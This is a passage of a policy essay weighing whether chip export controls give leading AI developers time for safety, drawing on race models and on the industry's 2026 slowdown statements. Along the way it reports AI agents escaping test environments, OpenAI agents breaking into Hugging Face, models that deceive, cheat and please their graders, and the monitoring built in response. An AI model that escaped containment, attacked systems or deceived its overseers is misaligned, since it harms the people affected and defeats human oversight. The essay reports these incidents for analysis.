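Trailing developers have had incidents too. Axios notes that Meta has reported its models escaping from their test environments. Trailing developers are probably less careful than the three leaders, since outside assessments mostly suggest this, but nobody has measured how much less careful they are about misalignment in particular.

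### How often, and how much harm

Even if the laggards are more careless, the danger from their systems depends on both the frequency of misbehaviour, which is how often a system does something its developers did not intend, and its severity, which is how much harm results. A weak model can misbehave often without endangering anyone but its user.

The British and American testers' simulated attack on a company network gives a rough idea of the difference. The table uses the average success rate of the two best models for the leader and Kimi K3's success rate for the laggard. The figures for how often a model attempts such an attack against its instructions are invented.

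| Developer | Forbidden attempts per 1,000 runs (invented) | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Successful attacks per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 | 65% | 6.5 |
| Laggard, equally careful | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Laggard, three times as careless | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| Laggard, ten times as careless | 100 | 10% | 10 |

The lagging developer's model has to misbehave 6.5 times as often as the leader's to do as much damage. The gap is wider for harder attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe result in the test of 41 software flaws, and at a success rate of zero, misbehaving more often would not produce that result.

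In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument about the Hugging Face attack. He notes that it hurt nobody and did little damage, but thinks more capable agents with the same misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. The forecast is a guess, and he was writing about a competitor's failure, though he says similar but less severe incidents happened at Anthropic. His argument doesn't depend on the 6-to-12-month timing. If misalignment stays as common as it is now, more capable models can do more harm, and frontier developers build those models first.

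The table describes only one moment, however. A laggard three to eight months behind will soon have the abilities the leader has today, and if it is ten times as careless, its models will then do more damage than the leader's did. Open weights make this worse, because thousands of people can run a published model with no monitoring. The danger will have shrunk somewhat by then, since defenders will have had those months to fix software flaws with the leaders' better models. But a level of ability that the leader passed safely can still be dangerous when the next developer reaches it.

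The argument began with the chance *p* that the leader's system is misaligned at the dangerous level and the chance *q* that the laggard's is. The 2026 incidents suggest that *p* is not small. For illustration, *p* could be set at 30%, the rate at which Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions in its simulated exercise. If the two chances are independent, the laggard then becomes the more likely source once *q* passes 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 43%, so it would not have to be much more careless than the leader.

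But the chances are probably not independent. Developers everywhere use similar training methods, and laggards train on the leaders' outputs, so a fault in the leader's system will often turn up in the laggard's as well. In the extreme case, the laggard fails whenever the leader does and sometimes when the leader doesn't. The laggard is then the first to fail with probability *q* − *p*, and the leader remains the likelier source as long as

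*p* > *q* − *p*, or *q* < 2*p*.

With *p* at 30%, the laggard has to fail more than 60% of the time. The truth presumably lies between these two cases. Someone who thinks the first catastrophe will come from a laggard therefore needs to show either that laggards are somewhere between 1.4 and 2 times as likely as leaders to build a misaligned system, or that leaders are much safer than their record in 2026 suggests. The first is possible, given the laggards' bad grades, but no test yet exists that could establish it.

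## Race models: does holding back a rival make the leader more careful?

The main reply to the argument is that holding rivals back gives the leader time to be careful. Economists and philosophers have built models of races that can test this reply. In the simplest models, which have two competitors, a longer lead makes the leader more careful. This effect mostly disappears when the leader also has a domestic competitor close behind that can buy just as many chips.

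### How a lead pays for safety

In the classic model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

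A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by dropping its own safety just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It holds back as long as

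*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or total safety if its lead is large enough. This is the most caution it can take without losing the race, and taking less would add risk with no benefit.

When enmity is 1, a leader with a lead of 0.1 chooses safety of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. With a lead of 0.8, the chance is 20%. If a chip control could widen the lead from 0.1 to 0.8, it would prevent most of the danger without placing any rule on the leader.

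Enmity matters as much as the lead. If it falls to 0.5, the same two leads give an 80% and a 0% chance of disaster, respectively. A control that doubles the lead but also doubles enmity leaves the risk unchanged, because Δ/*e* stays the same. Enmity between great powers could easily be high. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

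The result also depends on what the teams know about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the chance of disaster for two teams with enmity of 1, whose capabilities can differ by up to twice the whole range of safety. It is zero if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that doesn't know a rival is close behind has less reason to skimp on safety. But a leader that can't tell how far a control has set its rival back may not become more careful.

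The result depends more on two other assumptions. In the model, speed is useful only for beating the other teams, so a leader that is far ahead has no better use for its lead than safety. A real company also gains customers and revenue by moving faster, so it may prefer to lengthen its lead rather than use it for safety. If it does, a chip control on its rivals makes it richer without making it more careful.

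The model also assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so a more reckless laggard adds no risk unless it wins. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Players in an experiment are very different from DeepSeek's managers, but a chip control could plausibly make the leader more careful and the laggard less so.

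### How many months a control buys

Armstrong's leads have no units. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it, and measures the result in months. The follower advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and by copying, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap *G* each month. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks at a rate of

*a* + δ*G*.

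Copying slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. The follower therefore needs about 12 months, twice its original lag, to catch a leader that has stopped.

Gan then holds the follower back in different ways and calculates how long the leader can pause without losing its lead. The last column assumes that the leader uses all of that time for safety research.

| Restriction on the follower | Longest pause | Chance of a global catastrophe |
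|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.4 months | 24% |
| Its own research 25% slower | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Copying halved | 15.2 months | 18% |

If neither country pauses, the chance is 80%. Most of the benefit comes from the leader pausing. Hardware restrictions (the second and third rows) add about six weeks, and halving copying adds about twice as many. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so slowing the follower by 25% requires cutting its compute by about 44%. A control that had already lengthened the six-month lag before the pause began would add more time.

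The percentages are not forecasts. Gan takes the main inputs, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if the leading country develops AI at full speed, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The results also assume that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country finishes, perhaps because its AI can defend against the other's. If both countries pause for 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is 7% under this assumption, but 79% if each country has to finish safely on its own.

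The model does contain a good argument for holding a rival back. When Gan adds a domestic rule capping the leader's monthly risk, the chance of a catastrophe from the leader's own systems falls from 75% to 65%, but the global chance rises from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader late in the race, when systems are most dangerous, and an unrestrained follower catches up. Someone who favors strict rules for American developers therefore has some reason to want chip controls on China as well.

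But the leader in this model is a whole country, whose developers all stop together.

### A domestic competitor with the same chips

In Armstrong's model, Δ is the lead over the second team, whoever that is. If an American leader has a capability of 0.9, a Chinese team in second place has 0.6, and enmity is 1, then the lead is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. A chip control that lowers the Chinese team's capability to 0.1 raises the lead to 0.8 and reduces the chance of disaster to 20%.

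If we add a second American company with a capability of 0.8 and the same access to chips as the leader, the lead is only 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. The chip control doesn't change this, because it holds back only the team in third place. If the control also frees some chips and the two American companies share them equally, both speed up and the gap between them stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, and a defender of the controls can fairly object to that. OpenAI might mind a win by Anthropic much less than a Chinese developer would. If enmity can differ, the leader has to keep every rival from cutting corners to overtake it, so its safety can be no higher than the smallest value of

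Δ*ᵢ*/*eᵢ*,

where Δ*ᵢ* is the lead over rival *i* and *eᵢ* is how much that rival would mind the leader's success. Give the American competitor an enmity of 0.2. Its value is then 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5, while the Chinese developer's is 0.3 ÷ 1 = 0.3. The Chinese developer is now the one that limits the leader. Pushing it back to a lead of 0.8 raises the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.5, where the American competitor becomes the limit. The control helps, but it delivers less than half the gain it would bring if the American competitor didn't exist.

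The three leading American companies are within about a month or two of one another, while Chinese developers are three to eight months behind. If the leader is one month ahead of its American competitor and five months ahead of its Chinese one, the Chinese developer limits how careful the leader can be only if it minds the leader's success more than five times as much as the American competitor does. That may be true of governments, but it is harder to believe of companies competing for the same customers and investors.

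Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the domestic race with no foreign rival. Three equal companies each choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe would ruin all three, but each company considers only its own loss from the danger it adds. When they race, the companies spend half their compute on capabilities, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximised their joint value would cut that spending to almost nothing and the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

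If just one company slows to the pace the common rule would set, its competitors slow only a little, from 50% of their compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and that drop is about a quarter of the one the common rule would bring.

Gan also varies the number of companies. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two, 75% with three and 81% with four. If a Chinese developer is the fourth equal competitor and a chip control removes it from the race, the chance falls by six percentage points, from 81% to 75%. A common rule among the remaining three lowers it by 69 points. The six-point figure probably overstates the control's benefit, since Chinese developers already trail the leaders.

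These numbers depend on the model's inputs. Gan sets the strength of competition so that the companies spend half their compute on capabilities, and again takes the 75% from the AI Futures Project. If full-speed development carries only a 25% chance of catastrophe, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 points to 21. A single company's restraint looks weak in the model because arriving first brings a commercial advantage. Without that advantage, companies acting separately would slow down nearly as much as under the common rule.

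### Burning a lead or slowing down together

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes individual from collective restraint. A developer acting alone can burn a lead, which means slowing down only as much as it can without falling behind. It can also drop out of the race, which means slowing down even though others will pass it. Under collective restraint, several developers slow down because they have agreed to or because an outside authority, such as a government, makes them.

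Slowing down while ahead is attractive because it requires neither anyone else's agreement nor a powerful new institution, which could itself be dangerous. But the slowdown can last only as long as the lead, which may be short if everyone is racing, including the developers that mean to slow down later. A developer that drops out can still publish safety research for others to use, but dropping out doesn't stop them from building a dangerous system.

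Carlsmith is more hopeful about collective restraint within a country, because a national government already exists to enforce it. No such authority exists between countries, and many people assume that each will race whatever the other does. That situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each does better by racing whether or not the other does.

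Carlsmith argues that AI may be different because winning the race could kill the winner. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Here, America is the first country and China is the rival. To complete the example, we assume that each country values a future it leads at 1, a future the other leads at 0.5, a shared future at 0.75 and extinction at 0. We also assume that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table gives the expected value of each outcome.

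| | China goes slow | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **America goes slow** | America 0.68, China 0.68 | America 0.20, China 0.40 |
| **America rushes** | America 0.50, China 0.25 | America 0.35, China 0.33 |

If China rushes, America does better by rushing too (0.35 against 0.20). But if China goes slow, America does better by going slow (0.68 against 0.50), even with no treaty to enforce it. The same is true for China. This is a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and which one results depends on what each country expects of the other.

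America would rush even when China goes slow only if it valued a shared future at less than 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. If a shared future is halfway in value between an American-led and a Chinese-led one, America would have to value a Chinese-led future at less than 0.11, hardly better than extinction. Some American officials may feel that way. The example also assumes that both governments believe the risks are real. Carlsmith points out that an actor who doesn't think misalignment is a real danger may rush regardless and see no reason to sign an agreement, a situation worse than either game.

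A chip control could change the square in which America goes slow and China rushes. With a long enough lead, America could spend some time on safety and still finish first. If that reduced the chance of extinction to 30% (an invented figure), going slow would be worth 0.7 to America instead of 0.2, and America would do best to go slow whatever China did. This is the hope behind the controls, but it depends on America acting as a single player. If Anthropic and OpenAI each decide for themselves, neither can count on the other to go slow too.

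*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and both firms risk a disaster whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, constant racing at full speed by both firms isn't stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are stable, as in the stag hunt.

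One of their examples is in this middle range. If the leader slows down alone until a rival that never slows catches up, and then resumes racing, it ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. If it expects the rival to slow down too after catching up, slowing is the better choice. In that case, the leader slows down even as its lead shrinks, because it expects the follower to stop racing once they are level.

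That trust is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh find that when risk is moderate, firms stop holding back if too much time passes between building a model and releasing it, because a cheating firm can build a large lead before anyone notices. The leading American companies already keep stronger models in-house than the ones they release, and export controls don't make those models visible to competitors.

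### Greenblatt's four plans

Whether chip controls help with misalignment depends on who is willing to act on the danger. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has sorted the possibilities into four plans. He placed second among 413 entries in a 2025 AI forecasting contest, according to the blogger Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

Plan A is a strong international agreement that largely ends the race and gives everyone time for safety work. Greenblatt helped the AI Futures Project develop a detailed version, in which America and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Chip controls are not essential to reaching such an agreement and might hinder it, but control over the chip supply would help enforce it.

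In Plan B there is no such agreement, but the American government prioritizes securing a lead over other countries and using it to reduce the risk of misalignment. Chip controls help most here. The government that holds back China can also make its own companies slow down together, so none of them loses ground to a domestic competitor. If it only holds back China, the companies will use up the lead racing one another.

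Under Plan C, the leading company gets little help from government and uses its own lead for safety work. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises rough notes on what a responsible company in that position should work on. How much time the company has depends on its lead over the nearest developer that won't slow down. Holding China back adds nothing if that developer is American. If all the leading American companies are willing to slow down together and only Chinese ones are not, every month that the controls add is a month for safety. Defenders who expect controls to help under Plan C are, in effect, assuming that the leading American companies would be cautious.

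Under Plan D, the leading company doesn't take misalignment seriously enough to give up much of its lead, and a small group of concerned employees does what it can. The company would therefore not use a longer lead over China to slow down and work on safety. Chip controls could still reduce the danger if American systems were safer than Chinese ones for some other reason, but there is little evidence on whether they are.

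### Do controls make a deal harder?

People who agree that misaligned AI could be catastrophic still disagree sharply about the controls, mainly because they disagree about Plan A.

Defenders of the controls tend to think an agreement with China is unlikely. Without one, they would rather America had enough of a lead that it might take time to work on safety. They also think superintelligence built in America would probably be safer and reflect better values. They doubt that relaxing the controls would achieve much, because a unilateral concession might not make China more willing to negotiate and would certainly shrink America's lead.

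Opponents think the controls make a deal with China harder to negotiate. Chinese leaders see their country's history since the Opium Wars partly as a lesson in the danger of falling behind in technology, so they are unlikely to sign anything that keeps China in second place. Any deal would therefore have to set the same limit for both countries. The better the controls work, the more America would have to give up to meet that limit, and the harder it would be for an American president to agree. Opponents suggest that this may be why the superpowers agreed to limit nuclear arms only after the Soviet Union had more or less caught up.

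Some opponents would accept controls if America first offered China an agreement and China refused. America would then give the refusal as its reason for imposing them, much as Western governments tied sanctions on Russia to its invasion of Ukraine. Defenders reply that nobody can choose the order, because different parts of the American government want different things, and that weakening the controls while waiting for a deal would hurt Plan B without making Plan A much more likely.

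In Gan's model, the United States and China agree to freeze their capabilities where they are, so America keeps its lead. Each must be able to detect cheating and respond before the cheater gets ahead. A cheating follower that starts six months behind with less compute needs 12 months to overtake the frozen leader. If it had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. With equal compute, the two countries would never find an agreement worthwhile at the model's standard cost of monitoring. Chip controls therefore make a freeze easier to police by keeping China's compute low.

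Chip controls could also make a freeze less attractive to China. Gan's main example assumes that if the race resumed, each country would have an equal share of control over the outcome. Under that assumption, the agreement remains worth keeping for about 19 months. If the leader could expect a 60% share, the follower would gain less by cooperating and be more tempted to cheat, and the agreement would last only about three months. Gan varies compute and control over the outcome separately, but real chip controls would probably affect both, and the model can't show which effect is larger. There is also no evidence for the values it assigns to each country.

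The dispute therefore depends partly on which kind of deal people have in mind. If China would accept a freeze that left it behind, controls are useful because they would slow cheating. If it would accept only an equal ceiling, controls increase what America would have to give up to get a deal. The opponents' reading of Chinese politics seems plausible, but it is a guess about what a government would do in negotiations that haven't started. Friedman makes a related criticism of the AI Futures Project's plan in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that two countries can fear the same catastrophe and still be unable to agree on who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects military sites.

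How people argue for the controls may also matter. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (May 2025), Zvi attacked the decision to drop the AI Diffusion rule. He disagrees with putting victory over China ahead of human survival, but wrote that a government with that priority should at least "try and actually win".

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in a comment. He asked why trying to win was the least America could do, when it seemed the opposite of what would promote international cooperation. He thinks people in AI safety often make the mistake of "jumping down the slippery slope", where they decide that a bad outcome is inevitable and then grow impatient with anyone who isn't moving towards it fast enough.

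Another commenter, orthonormal, defended the post by saying that Zvi was writing for readers who already wanted America to win, to show them that even their own goal required chip restrictions. That is a fair account of the logic, and an argument aimed at people in power has to start from what they believe. But if the race is a stag hunt, Ngo has the stronger point, because Chinese officials can also read such arguments, and the more often they hear that America is determined to win, the less reason they have to go slow.

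A third commenter, Thane Ruthenis, went further. He welcomed American mistakes that deprived the country's AI companies of chips, energy or talent, because he thought other countries would use those resources less effectively to build dangerous AI. He conceded that keeping the chip supply under Western control could make it easier to ban the most dangerous research later, but said he would give that up for a few more years before such AI arrives.

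## What companies and governments have done with the lead

A leader could use its extra time for safety, but there is only one real case to judge by. American developers have been ahead of Chinese ones, with chip controls in force, for as long as anyone has measured the gap. For most of that time they used the lead to go faster. In the second half of 2026, after several frightening incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic began to slow parts of their work, usually by weeks.

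### Keeping the lead and adding to it

OpenAI increased its computing power about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025, which is not how a company behaves when it is burning a lead.

Anthropic worried more openly about misalignment, but it too argued mainly for staying ahead. In an early 2025 interview, ChinaTalk asked Amodei how someone from a community that had long warned about races came to support export controls. He answered that the two positions "aren't really opposed" and that a race still concerned him. That December, Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He also faulted the Biden administration for doing too little to maintain and extend the American lead. In an essay on how the competition might look in 2028, Anthropic wrote that the present task was largely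 to avoid squandering the advantage by making it easier for China to catch up. A company that deliberately slowed down to work on safety would also be using up its advantage.

In February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It made the change in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles such risks. Part of its reasoning concerned what happens when one developer pauses alone.

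Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by June Anthropic had become the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and had disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code. The call for a pause is consistent with the February decision, because a pause that covers every developer doesn't change the leader's rank.

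### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a letter in which employees of frontier AI labs ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools to slow AI development across the whole frontier. The signatories say that nobody has these tools, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They warn that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that society may need the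 option to buy time.

The request is modest. The tools would slow development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), so people could sign without wanting a slowdown now. This probably helped attract senior executives as well as staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. Some signatories wanted much more. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race.

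The letter's signatories worked for companies that led China by somewhere between three and eight months, yet they thought no company could realistically slow down alone. That is some evidence against the expectation that a lead over China will make companies careful.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI did slow down alone, shortly afterwards. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause training. In early August it also delayed Astra, a model it thought might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios wrote that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models over such a concern.

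OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the attack. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then let the work resume one job at a time. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and held its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment. Pausing these runs was sensible because reinforcement learning seems to teach models to please their graders.

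OpenAI also built a monitoring system that uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it watches. Suppose it added 20% to everything OpenAI does, which it doesn't. The same work would then need 1.2 times the compute, and a company whose compute grows fourfold a year would make up the difference in

ln 1.2 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 0.13 years,

or just under seven weeks. Even a short lead could pay for that.

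When OpenAI published these measures, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Despite the new precautions, OpenAI's agents escaped from a secure test environment again in September, and the company paused training a second time (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Earlier that month, OpenAI had described how AI was accelerating the company's own research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped the industry would slow down (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

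### A slower frontier and fewer chips for China

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his essay calling for the industry to pace itself. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents would do.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the time. He compares studying the alignment of the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers have something to work on. He believes an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

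Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

In the same essay, he urged the American government to refuse China both powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted it to act against smugglers and stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. So Amodei wants the frontier to slow down while the American lead grows. This position is coherent and is the main reply to the case against chip controls, and Amodei is in a position to act on it.

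Chip controls may not provide as long a lead as Amodei wants. By the rough formula used earlier, in which effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a one-year lead requires 12 times as much compute as the follower has, and a two-year lead requires 12 × 12, or 144 times as much. Ending all smuggling would give the United States an advantage of about 31 to 1. By the formula, that could provide the shortest lead he asks for but falls far short of the longest, and the measured lead has usually been shorter than the formula predicts.

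*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines possible legislation. Amodei still wants to maintain export controls, and he calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he also makes two numerical commitments.

The smaller one is a waiting period, which Anthropic calls an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. If each model helps build the next, these waits slow the cycle and give people time to find a model's faults before it shapes its successor.

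Anthropic has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage announcing the delay. Amodei writes that no incident prompted the decision, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary.

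Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He is judging the time spent on caution by how much of the lead it uses up, as he should under the theory of burning a lead. Some of that time is spent guarding the weights, which protects the lead as well as the public, because a thief who copied them would catch up immediately.

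### OpenAI's proposal for a ceiling

OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, starts from the belief that AI should increase people's power and leave them in charge. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, treat this belief as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They credit commercial competition with driving progress, giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power, and they do not oppose racing in itself.

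*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal under which developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew.

To measure progress OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N to the *N* words that actually come next, its perplexity is

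exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower scores are better. Perplexity is easy to calculate, which is an advantage in a shared rule. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity might miss the kind of progress that caused the trouble in July.

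Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious developers don't fall behind, and they say OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They don't propose where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's main offer depends on everyone else taking part, whereas Anthropic's essay included a delay that the company had already begun.

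### Weeks of delay against months of lead

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates how long each measure would delay two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The table compares his estimates with the range of measured leads over China in 2026.

| Measure | Delay | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of an 8-month lead |
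|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay, at face value | 6 weeks | 46% | 17% |
| The same, Lifland's estimate for dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | 2–3% | about 1% |
| 14-day wait, AI research automated | 2 weeks | 15% | 6% |
| 14-day wait, white-collar work automated | 4 weeks | 31% | 12% |
| 60–90-day wait, AI research automated | 2 months | 67% | 25% |
| 60–90-day wait, white-collar work automated | 3.5–5 months | 117–167% | 44–63% |

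The pretraining delay shrinks from six weeks to a few days because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks his model slightly understates the effect. His figures for the 14-day wait assume Anthropic maintains the wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, which it has not promised to do. Anthropic has not adopted the 60-to-90-day wait, which Amodei suggests as a starting point for legislation. Lifland generously assumes this longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. Each estimate is the middle of a very wide range.

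If Lifland is roughly right, Anthropic has so far given up very little of the lead over China and could have delayed much longer without a Chinese developer passing it. The proposed law, however, could use up a short lead.

The controls may also have cancelled some of the time gained, by speeding up the leading developers. If those developers could use the chips refused to China, they are one to two months ahead of where they would have been, based on the earlier estimate. That is about as long as Anthropic's delay taken at face value, and far longer than the few days Lifland attributes to it.

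### Rivals, antitrust law and shareholders

Anthropic's main difficulty was competition from OpenAI. The two companies' best public models were roughly tied in November, so Anthropic had almost no domestic lead to use up, and a six-week delay was longer than the gap between them. In Carlsmith's terms, the delay was closer to briefly dropping out of the race than to using up a lead.

Anthropic may have found it easier to slow down because OpenAI had slowed down too. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, observes that OpenAI lost about the same amount of time to safety problems in the autumn. Two companies that slow down by similar amounts keep their relative positions without needing an agreement, which might be illegal.

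Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic promised each other to train fewer models or release them later, a court could treat this as an agreement between two dominant companies to limit output. The legal risk comes from exchanging promises, since each company may slow down on its own and say publicly that others should too. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

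State politicians have urged the companies to coordinate anyway, though their support would not protect anyone from a federal antitrust case. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinating the pace of AI development was likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

The law thus permits a company to restrain itself but discourages companies from agreeing on a common rule. In Gan's model of three equal companies, a common rule reduced the chance of catastrophe about four times as much as one company's restraint did. A federal limit would avoid this problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring.

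Shareholders are another reason to keep delays short. Roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios, and a record one-third of the country's wealth depends on those shares. Anthropic went public less than two weeks before Amodei announced the delay. As a public benefit corporation, it lets its directors weigh a public mission against profit, which gives them some room to put safety first. But shareholders can still sell, and a government whose voters own the shares also has a reason to dislike a slowdown.

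### Too slow or not slow enough

Some policymakers and people at American companies think a unilateral slowdown would benefit China, whose open-weight models are catching up. Amodei agrees that a full pause would. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he defends pacing on the grounds that America has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to slow China down.

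A six-week delay is much shorter than even the lowest estimate of the lead, so it would help Chinese developers only a little. It would help them even less because they learn partly from the outputs of American models, and slower American progress leaves them less to learn from. The objection is stronger against a delay of a year or two, which Amodei thinks would make a large difference.

A post on X archived by The Code, an AI newsletter, defends pacing by arguing that the version Anthropic prefers would regulate the pace of only the very best models. This would hurt the leading companies' business and help their challengers. Current chip controls help the leaders and hurt the challengers, so a government that adopted both policies would restrain both groups.

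Other critics doubt that companies will really restrain themselves. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay didn't slow Anthropic down. Jacob Young replies that a fake delay would be so egregious that somebody would blow the whistle. Neither can prove from the announcement whether the delay was real, but the outside evaluators who have begun work at Anthropic might be able to if their access covers training schedules.

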